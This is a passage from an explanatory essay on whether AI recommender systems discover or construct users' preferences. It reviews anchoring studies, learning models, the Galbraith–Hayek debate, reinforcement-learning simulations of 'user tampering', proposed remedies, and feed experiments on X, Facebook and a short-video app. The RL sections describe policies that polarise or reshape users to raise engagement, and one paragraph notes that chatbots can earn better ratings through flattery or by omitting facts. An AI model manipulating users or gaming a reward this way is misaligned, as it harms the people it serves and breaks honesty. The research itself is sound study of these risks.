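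The true effect is probably smaller than that. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis re-examined it with common market goods and found very weak anchoring, as Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Some reported failures to replicate are disputed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that another team's reported failure was entirely consistent with the original result. Maniadis pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in economics* and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchors are random numbers or people have money at stake. Both conditions applied in the keyboard experiment. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* that designs in this field routinely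 have a 30% chance or less of detecting the effect they test for, so statistically significant results tend to overstate its size.

Preference reversals are therefore stronger evidence for construction than the social security number results, though this evidence is also limited. The two casino bets were worth the same on average, so the choice between them was close. The students were unsure how a keyboard compared with money but quite sure how it compared with a trackball. The first premise requires only that some preferences be open, and these experiments show that some are. They do not show that anyone's liking for bluegrass or for feuding chefs was open beforehand.

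According to Franklin and colleagues, Ariely and Norton argued in 2008 that behaviour often comes before a preference and leads to it, so a taste might grow out of very little. Precedent is one way this could happen. The listener lets a bluegrass track play on Monday, remembers on Thursday that she listened to bluegrass, and takes this as a sign that she likes it. But a track that starts by itself may be a much weaker precedent than the students' answers, because they had to say yes or no to a price and she didn't have to decide anything.

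### Learning when someone else picks the samples

The main evidence that preferences are constructed is that people give shifting and inconsistent answers about them. But Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, show that a rational person with fixed tastes can produce similar patterns if somebody else decides what she gets to try.

In their model, each good, or each feature of a good, has a true value to the consumer. The value never changes, but she does not know it. Her enjoyment of a bundle of two features is

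u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + noise

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each feature, β₁ and β₂ are their true values, and α is a baseline that she knows. She estimates the values from all her past experiences by ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a sum like this to data. After each new bundle she compares what she felt with what she expected. The difference is her surprise, and it determines how far she revises her estimates.

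Suppose the two features are close vocal harmony, actually worth 8 to the listener, and fast banjo playing, actually worth 2, with a baseline of zero. Every track the app plays has one unit of each, so she gets 10 from each track. She believes that the harmony and the banjo are worth 5 apiece. Those values also add up to 10, so nothing prompts her to revise her belief. Believing 9 and 1 would fit just as well. More tracks of the same kind would not correct her, because she only experiences the total.

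Then a friend plays her a solo banjo record. She expects 5 and gets 2. Since she is sure of the total, she concludes that the harmony must be worth 8, and from then on she looks for singing and skips the instrumentals. Anyone watching her account would think her taste had suddenly changed, although neither true value has. The app had been influencing what she believed she wanted by never playing one feature without the other.

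Della Lena and colleagues mostly study less extreme cases, in which the consumer has had some chance to separate the features. A provider can then not only stop her learning but also, with the right mixture of features, make her fonder of something she already overrates. Suppose the listener once heard the harmony alone on a bad day and rated it 5, heard a banjo alone on a good day and also rated it 5, and gave 10 to a track with both. Her estimates are again 5 and 5. Now the app plays a track with three units of harmony and two of banjo. She expects 25 and, leaving noise aside, gets 28. Her estimate for the harmony rises to about 5.7, which is closer to the truth. But she cannot tell for certain which feature made the track better than she expected, so her estimate for the banjo also rises, to about 5.2, further from its true value of 2.

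A provider that knows nothing about a listener's tastes can still slow her learning about them by repeating the combinations of features she has heard most often. Many recommenders already favour popular items, which the model implies slows discovery even if no one intends it. She learns faster when the provider plays features that rarely occur together, or plays them one at a time.

A monopolist that knew both a customer's true values and her mistakes would sometimes want to reveal the truth. Suppose she thinks one product is worth 9 more than it costs to make, while the product that suits her best is worth 7 more than its cost. The monopolist earns more by keeping her mistaken. If the better product were worth 12 more than its cost, the monopolist would earn more by helping her discover it. Della Lena and colleagues give Microsoft Office as an example of helpful bundling, since many people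 bought it for Word and came to value Excel because it was included.

This is a mathematical model rather than evidence about real listeners, and it assumes that people have fixed values, which a believer in construction would dispute. But it does show that unstable answers don't prove there was nothing to discover. The casino results are harder to explain this way. People knew the odds and payoffs of both bets, and it is hard to see what they could have learned that would make the long shot more attractive only when they set a price. Della Lena and colleagues suggest treating the context of a question as part of the bundle, but the model is then less about people learning what they like by tasting it.

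### Telling the models apart

Ratings taken while people listen would help show whether a listener was discovering a fixed value. If she was, her first bluegrass track should have given her about as much pleasure as her hundredth, and only her expectations should have changed. If she was training her ear or acquiring a new taste, her pleasure should have grown. Her ratings would not be enough to tell a trained ear from a new taste, and the choice between those descriptions depends mostly on which theory proves more useful.

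Whether preferences are discovered or constructed should affect whether early differences in experience have lasting effects. Researchers could randomly assign ten thousand newcomers to different first months of music, then let all of them try every style and feature separately for long enough to correct their mistakes. The effect of the first month should disappear if the newcomers were discovering values they already had, but persist if that month built their preferences. If the groups ended up with the same taste, a long shared course of listening might have built it, so the researchers would have to vary the later months as well.

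The evidence points both ways. Preference reversals disappear in markets with feedback, which suggests discovery, although people who lose money whenever they are inconsistent may just learn to be consistent. Another experiment by Ariely and colleagues favours construction. They played a loud, unpleasant 30-second sound to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need in each of nine rounds, with real money and real noise. Those who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40. The starting figure kept its influence as people gained experience. They had all heard the sound before naming a payment, so not knowing what it was like cannot explain the gap. The doubts about anchoring apply here too,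 but anyone who thinks preferences are discovered would have to explain this result.

In some cases, no observation could show whether a preference was discovered or constructed. If the listener never hears harmony and banjo apart, values of 8 and 2 will fit everything she does no better than 5 and 5, and introspection will not help her. The claim that her true values are 8 and 2 is only an assumption of the model, and someone who thinks preferences are constructed could just as well say that she has no true values. One-time decisions raise a similar difficulty, since someone who leaves a career after talking to a chatbot cannot go back and try the alternative.

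The choice of model matters because the two readings of production need different things.

| Model | What an app can change | Causal reading | Constitutive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Prices, information and skill | Holds only for derived preferences | Fails |
| Discovery | Her estimates of what she likes | Holds for what she believes she wants, but not for the true values | Fails for preferences |
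| Construction | The ranking itself | Holds if the ranking lasts and she would have built a different one without the app | Can hold, if the question was open and the app helped to settle it |

The constitutive reading of preference therefore depends on preferences being constructed. The causal reading could also hold outside all three models, if an app overcame a listener's firm dislike of banjos. Even if the discovery model is right about everything, the app can affect self-understanding. The listener who wrongly attributes her enjoyment to the banjo may buy one and tell her friends that she is a banjo person, when she really enjoys the singing.

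### Galbraith, Hayek and what AI adds

Some object that an app is nothing special, because people's wants have always come from others. Two economists argued over a version of this objection around 1960, before recommender systems existed.

Galbraith, in *The Affluent Society* (1958), held that a person's wants cannot be urgent unless they are "original with himself". He thought that production creates wants, because households start to want what their neighbours buy and because advertisers set out to create wants directly. He called this the dependence effect. Economists who cite such wants to defend more production are, he wrote, like an onlooker applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel it is turning itself. A hungry man does not need an advert to make him want food, so Galbraith concluded that wants that advertising can create are not very urgent.

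Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that most wants come from society. He wrote that the innate ones are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. He rejected Galbraith's argument that this makes the learned wants unimportant. If it did, he argued, literature would be worth very little, since nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to like poetry.

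Hayek was right about that, and his point applies to the bluegrass fan. An app introduced her to the music, but that doesn't make her pleasure in it worth less. His argument also makes the claim that AI systems produce preferences look trivial, though. If people learn almost all their wants from their surroundings, they will unsurprisingly learn some from software. A defender of the claim has to show what AI adds to the influence of neighbours, schools and shop windows.

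Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He argued that none can, because each producer is only one influence among many and the consumer chooses between all their offers. Even if only one producer were pressuring her, the example of other people would soon offset that pressure. A recommender weakens both protections because it selects which offers a user sees and, on a social platform, which other people she sees enjoying them.

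The defender can point to the combination of adjustment to the individual, a feedback loop and scale, though none of these is new on its own. A grandmother with a banjo can notice what makes a child smile and adjust to that child, but she has only a few grandchildren. A radio station can reach millions, but it plays them all the same record. A recommender can adjust to each of a hundred million people, and it learns from their responses, so the songs it plays today affect the data it uses to choose tomorrow's.

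These differences in design do not show that the results differ. A system that adjusts to the individual might be better at finding what she already likes, in which case it would shape her less than the radio did. She also has friends and other apps, and in the example above, one solo banjo record was enough to correct her mistake about the banjo. The defender has to show that the system gives people lasting tastes they would not have formed from radio or a random playlist, and that the difference is big enough to matter. That takes field experiments in which researchers change what people see and then measure what they want.

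## Why a system that predicts preferences can gain by changing them

Hayek thought that no producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. A recommender might change what they want without anyone intending it, because the change can raise the score that engineers trained it to raise. Computer scientists call this an incentive, by which they mean that the best-scoring policy is one that changes the user, not that the software has wishes.

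A policy is a rule for choosing what to show, based on what has happened so far. The ranking formula described earlier is a short-sighted policy, since it scores each item by the immediate response it predicts. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards policies that maximise long-run engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. These systems typically use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. If what a user sees today affects what she will want next week, that total depends partly on how her preferences change. A policy can then increase the total by moving her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

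### Ten sessions with two items

In an invented example, an app shows a user one of two items in each session, and its reward is the number of clicks. She clicks on item B with probability 0.5, however often she has seen it. She clicks on item C with probability 0.3 at first, and each showing raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.9.

| Sessions | Expected clicks if the app always shows B | Expected clicks if it always shows C |
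|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

A policy that looks one session ahead compares B's 0.5 with C's 0.3 and shows B every time. Over ten sessions, the best policy is to show C every time. The first two showings of C lose a total of 0.3 clicks compared with B, the third breaks even, and every later one gains. The engineers asked only for clicks, and the policy changes the user without anyone having to plan it.

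To find this policy, the app needs records in which people who have seen C several times click on it more, but it does not need any concept of preference. On a large platform those records can come from other users, so the app can find the policy even if it has never shown C to this user. Someone must have seen C repeatedly, though, so a system that had only ever shown B would not have the data.

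The numbers would be the same if she were discovering a taste for C that she had all along. The app gains 1.9 clicks either way. So neither a rising click rate nor an incentive to show C proves that the app produced a preference.

If C is a whole category, the system may also have been learning about her. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that underrates someone's interest in a category rarely shows it, and so collects little evidence of its mistake. A temporary campaign that shows more of the category provides that evidence, and the feed changes because the system has learned from her responses. This explanation predicts the largest effects among users about whom the system was least certain. But those users also tend to be new, and new users' tastes may be the least settled, so large effects among them could also mean that their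 preferences changed.

In another version of the argument, the system gains by making users more predictable. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms built to maximise clicks do this, often by making users' politics more extreme. Suppose one viewer wants either comedy or news each evening, at random and equally often, while another always wants news. An app that can offer one programme an evening will satisfy the first viewer half the time and the second every time. If the app changed the first viewer so that he always wanted news, it would double his clicks, even if he enjoyed the news no more than before.

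### The formal version

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change along with the person. Their model has these parts:

- s_t is the external situation at step t, such as what the app has shown so far.
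- θ_t is the user's cognitive state, which covers her preferences and anything else that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions.
- a_t is the system's action, here the item it shows.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward for a step, as a person in cognitive state θ would evaluate it.
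- H is the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards, known as its horizon.

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement in effect chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

In the click example, θ_t is the probability that she would click on C. The transition rule adds 0.1 to it whenever a_t is C, up to 0.9. The reward is 0.5 for showing B and θ_t for showing C. Her responses supply the reward at each step, and the system's actions affect θ, so a policy that maximises the sum of rewards also influences the preferences that determine later rewards.

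Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. They consider a simple case with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. They prove that every optimal policy makes the switch if the horizon is long enough and the system can get a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it. The user of B and C changes in several small steps, but the same reasoning applies. C eventually gets 0.9 a session and B gets 0.5, so a long enough horizon would make up for any initial loss.

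Shortening the horizon removes the reason to invest in C, but it can make other kinds of influence more attractive. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and only a system with a longer horizon can take that loss of trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A system with a short horizon can also change people as a side effect that doesn't serve its objective, as the feud feed did.

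Chatbots can have a similar problem. Developers often train them on people's comparisons of finished answers, so the reward comes from people the answers have already influenced. Flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient facts can all earn a better rating.

### Two simulations

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tested the argument on simulated users. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items closer to their preferences. All the users started with preferences near 130 degrees. They chose from lists of items, usually picking ones that suited them, and formed expectations about what the system would offer next. They then shifted their preferences towards what those expectations made it convenient to like, while still giving some weight to what they already liked. The researchers made users choose less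 randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there.

The policy trained for long-run engagement moved users' preferences far from where they started and gathered them in one region of the circle. A short-sighted policy moved them the same way, but less far. The long-run policy earned 7.49 units of engagement on average, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues also used users' initial preferences to score the items they chose. On that measure the short-sighted policy scored 1.99 and the long-run policy scored −0.08, which means the long-run policy's users ended up choosing items that would have been worth almost nothing to them at the start.

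In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a news app that made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Of the five simulated users, the one on the strong left began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The program earned rewards for clicks and kept count of what it had recommended and what the user had clicked on. The simulation used one rule for how users changed: a post from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from his own side afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption loosely on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others.

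The program showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. It then returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whose preferences recommendations could not change, mostly got centrist posts.

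The polarising policy earned little more than a crude one that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept arriving at the polarising policy although a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The small advantage also gives some reason to doubt that real platforms would learn the same policy, since noise could easily hide it. The study used a basic learning method that provably converges on the best policy, while commercial systems need methods without that guarantee.

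Both teams assumed rules for how their simulated users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on the incentive to change preferences, and that not every real setting will be like that. The simulations therefore show that ordinary training methods can find a preference-changing policy when one that increases reward exists. Whether one exists for real users depends on how their preferences respond, which the simulations don't test.

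Changing such assumptions can reverse the result. If each showing of C added 0.02 instead of 0.1, C would earn 3.9 clicks over ten sessions against 5 for B, and would need 21 sessions to catch up. People may also resist, as in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), which models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to prevent large changes in their preferences.

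### Remedies and their baselines

To limit a system's influence on preferences, designers have to choose a baseline to compare the user with, such as her past self or the person she would have become without the system.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed treating certain preference changes as safe and penalising a policy for straying far from them, which keeps it within a "trust region". They used two baselines, the user's starting preferences and the preferences she would have developed with a feed of randomly chosen items, which they called natural preference shifts. The penalised policy maximised the sum of three scores for the items she picked, which measured their value by her current, starting and random-feed preferences. In the simulation, the penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised the items' value by users' starting preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

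A real company cannot look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what the simulated users saw and chose. Policies trained on this model did nearly as well. The model still rated the penalised policies above the unpenalised ones, although it overrated the unpenalised ones.

In the click example, whether the penalty keeps the app on B depends on the weights and the horizon the designers pick. We can score each showing by her current preferences and by her starting preferences, with equal weight, leaving out the random feed. Over ten sessions C scores 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9 and B scores 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0, so the penalty narrowly keeps the app on B. Over eleven sessions C scores higher, by 11.1 to 11.0. If she was in fact discovering a taste for C, settings that favor B would keep her from discovering it.

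A random feed is not neutral either. If most of a music catalogue is dance music, people who are played random songs from it will learn to like dance music. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to know how people's tastes would develop if people could take in everything available and fully control the process, but they used random items as a practical substitute.

Scoring everything by the user's starting preferences does not always remove the incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial evaluation will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that an app built this way would also serve people badly if they developed new interests on their own, because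 it would keep relying on their outdated preferences.

Ashton and Franklin argue that causal comparisons cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They propose consulting what they call meta-preferences, which are second-order desires such as the wish to like mushrooms. People also care how their preferences change. Someone might enjoy acquiring a taste by exploring but object to acquiring the same taste through a hidden campaign. A recommender that could forecast its effects could ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show a user that it has classified her as a fan of 1970s musicals and let her reject that label.

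This approach lets the user choose the baseline, which seems clearly better than a random feed. But it needs good forecasts of how recommendations will change people. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences first and then get permission for the other changes. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences but leave open how hard they would be to change. It also matters when the app asks, because the man with the feud feed might have refused on his first day and agreed six months later.

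Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's evaluations should count when they change, and compare eight possible objectives for an AI system. In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos, but if a recommender shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them. The first video is worth −100 to him and each later one +100, so a system that adds up his evaluations as they occur will convert him whenever it has at least three steps.

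| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's own at the end | It rewards any influence that leaves him satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person's own at the start | It can lock in early preferences or, as with the poet, reward changing them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | It gives up on helping him improve on them, and can still reward influence |
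| Constrained real-time reward | His own at each moment, with no departure from the natural course | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | His own at the current step only | It still rewards clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | They have to decide which one that is |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could come to have | It may allow nothing except doing nothing |

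ParetoUD permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then selects a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on under some of those sets without doing worse under others. Bob's preferences before and after the change conflict so completely that inaction is the only permitted policy.

The result of the test also depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means a blank screen, always showing C passes, because C has some value even to a user who clicks on it 30% of the time. If it means an app that always shows B, C fails, because by her starting preferences ten showings of C are worth 3 clicks and ten of B are worth 5. Carroll and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to settle mathematically which influence is desirable. If the conspiracy videos were replaced with piano lessons that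 a child hates at first and later treasures, the same numbers would seem to favour influence.

In their 2026 proposal, constructive alignment, Kanwal and Tran treat the course of a person's preferences as a control problem. An engineer who controls the temperature of a furnace keeps it within limits as it changes, and they want designers to do something similar for a system's influence on people. They write the transition rule as

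(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

where x is the state of the world, θ the person's layered preferences, b her beliefs about the world and a the system's action. The remaining symbol, m, stands for the design of the interaction, such as how the app frames options or asks for feedback. Keeping a and m apart helps an investigator work out whether the learned policy or the company's interface changed someone.

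The system should improve the person's well-being over all its dealings with her, as far as it can estimate, within five constraints. It should not cause too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments. When she looks back, she should still endorse what happened. The system should limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, and should not add to the factual errors behind them. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

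The limit on influence compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here E_π[θ_t] is her expected preference state at time t under the system's policy, E_π₀[θ_t] is the same under the baseline, and d measures the distance between them. The sum of these gaps over time must stay within a budget. In the click example, suppose the baseline is a feed that always shows B. If the app always shows C instead, the gap in her probability of clicking on C grows from 0 in the first session to 0.6 in the seventh and stays there, which adds up to 3.9 over ten sessions. A budget of 4 allows the whole change, but a budget of 2 does not. Kanwal and Tran also cap each Δ_t to limit the speed of change, but as written, that rule limits the size of the gap at any moment, so it treats a gap that opened over years the same as one that opened overnight.

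Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the budget, the distance measure and the baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention as a baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they accept that non-intervention is the wrong standard when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Their requirement that the person endorse the result has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion. The other constraints might prevent that conversion, but only if their limits are tight enough, and the company that profits from the engagement will set those limits unless a regulator or the users have a say.

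### Have deployed systems learned to do this?

YouTube has used reinforcement learning on its live site. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one change to the system nearly tripled how often it nominated videos from outside the historically top ranks, and another raised watch time by 0.85%. The engineers' paper did not isolate the benefit of accounting for a recommendation's later effects on the user. The improvement may have come entirely from matching videos better to tastes people already had.

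zdgroff doubted that current algorithms change preferences in the way Russell describes, and asked for evidence. Any gain from making people more predictable, the post argued, would probably disappear beneath noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like to click on. One reply mentioned a paper on Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, but that paper did not establish that the system changed anyone's preferences. Another commenter noted that extreme political content attracts clicks immediately, so a completely short-sighted system would show it too.

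The same commenter suggested a test much like the choice between B and C. Researchers would let an algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do. If the algorithm regularly chose the polarising item despite getting fewer immediate clicks, the simpler explanation would not be enough to account for its choices.

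Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for a trend in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The study used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is roughly the amount of rating activity in a genre between a high point and a low point in a reader's interest. The barrier rose over the two decades among the 50,626 users, out of about 15 million, who had enough ratings and a clear change of interest. But the data don't include what Amazon recommended, and readers may have changed how they rate books. Even if the recommendations did make interests harder to change, that would not mean the system had learned to do this because doing so improved its results.

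None of this shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change preferences for gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering clarifies what would. They call tampering learnable when a system can influence users' interests and would get more reward by doing so, which they believe is true of nearly all leading designs based on reinforcement learning. A system exploits tampering only if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

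A company could approximate that comparison by training one policy on simulated users whose tastes respond to the feed and another on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed. Where the two policies recommend different things, the first would have learned to rely on changing users' tastes. The company would then need to assign real users to each policy at random, because their tastes may not change as they do in the simulation.

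## Evidence from recommender systems

Researchers have randomly assigned millions of users to different feeds on X, Facebook, Instagram, Netflix and two Asian short-video apps. They recorded what people watched, shared and followed, and sometimes asked about their political opinions, but they did not design the experiments to test whether a recommender produces preferences. How much the records show about people's tastes depends on how each experiment worked.

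### What would count as evidence

Suppose a music company wanted to know whether its app turns people into bluegrass fans. A convincing experiment would have five features.

1. Random assignment. Chance decides which listeners get bluegrass in their playlists. Otherwise the listeners who get it are the ones the app already expected to like it.
2. Measurement away from the feed. People play what is in front of them, so more bluegrass in a playlist leads to more bluegrass plays whatever the listener wants. The company should find out what she wants somewhere the recommender has no control, for example by giving her a voucher for any concert in town.
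3. The same options for everyone. Both groups choose from the same list and have time to try what is on it, which gives the other group a chance to discover the same taste.
4. A delay. The company makes both groups' playlists alike and waits some weeks before measuring, because a catchy chorus can stay in someone's head for days.
5. A way to tell tastes from beliefs. A listener may pick the bluegrass concert because the app led her to think that the crowds are friendly. The company could give everyone the same facts and see whether the difference remains.

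A study with all five would establish production in the causal sense, at least for bluegrass. Establishing it in the constitutive sense would also require evidence that the listeners' preferences were open beforehand.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) used this setting to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to a feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Surveys before and after this period were completed by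 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

About three quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the study amounted to two experiments. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who didn't, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one. The table shows the effect of switching in percentage points.

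| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

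All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching it off is. The researchers also combined every question about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved that index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of party identification and how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other. The estimate for switching on was −0.004 standard deviations.

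The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, although the sample is too small to be sure. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. If that pattern is real, the feed mostly changed the views of people who were already receptive.

Switching off had no detectable effect, and a shortage of participants cannot explain this, since that half of the experiment was three times larger. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12, but it rose by 0.02. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of roughly 0.045 either way.

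Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched it on started following more conservative activists, and a follow lasts until the user cancels it. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who stayed on the chronological setting. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

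This explanation makes it harder to say what had persisted. A woman might start following three activists in August because the algorithm showed her their posts. When she goes back to the chronological feed in October, she still sees their posts every morning, and they may be sustaining her opinions. If she unfollowed the three accounts, her views might or might not drift back within a month. We can't tell from the experiment, and the lasting change may have been more in the information she received than in her.

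The evidence for lasting effects is also incomplete, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues instead infer persistence from people who were already using the algorithm before the study began, and those people may differ from the ones who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that personality differences, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

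Of the five requirements, the experiment does well on random assignment, and it measured opinions using the same survey questions for everyone. It had no delay before the survey, which people answered while they were still on their assigned feeds. It also did not separate tastes from beliefs. Ranking crime above health care is a preference, but someone who has read about crime for seven weeks may rank it higher simply because she thinks there is more of it. Her basic preference, to be safe, need not have changed.

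### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The switch changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Companion studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources found no detectable effect on attitudes either.

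The Meta researchers tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, though people often cite these results as evidence that feeds do not influence opinions. Switching off the algorithm on X did not change opinions either. We should expect both sets of results if the algorithm has its main effect early, by leading people to accounts they then keep following.

A simpler explanation is that Facebook's feed never had much effect on political opinions. X is a more political platform, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured conservative posts, so it may have influenced opinions even if Facebook's did not. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to switch on Facebook's algorithm for people who had never had it, and such people are hard to find. Until someone does this, we can learn little from Meta's null results about how its users formed their views.

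Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the first explanation somewhat better. Gauthier and colleagues note that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced users' political polarisation. Quitting in 2020 also lowered users' reported support for Trump, although that effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Quitting removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm, but it also removes friends, groups and everything else on Facebook, so we cannot know which of them mattered.

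Changing how the algorithm ranks posts can have an effect even where removing the algorithm does not. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms. The alternatives ran through a browser extension that participants installed, and changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. That measure includes the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one, which fell by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day.

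Stafford notes in *Another algorithm is possible* that all five algorithms lowered hostility, but only two did so by a statistically significant amount. The larger of those two effects was 0.044 standard deviations, from an algorithm that added news to people's feeds. Stafford takes the pattern as a sign that the platforms' own algorithms polarise people by default. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain about a similar experiment on X suggested that some studies find effects and others do not because changing how much people see of each side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable impact.

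Warmth towards a party is useful to measure here because it is an evaluation, not just a belief about facts. The participants were also established users, so prior use had not made their feelings immune to the feed. But a shift of 0.03 standard deviations is small, and would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile.

### Giving people an average feed

A chronological feed is still personalised, because it consists of posts from accounts the user chose. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that removed more of the personalisation. It took place on a TikTok-like Indian short-video app with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop to keep its real name secret. For two million users, the company replaced the algorithm's learned profile of their tastes with a random profile close to the average. Six million others kept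 their usual feeds. The experiment ran from February to December 2023. Users had agreed to such tests in the app's terms and conditions, but they did not know they were part of this one.

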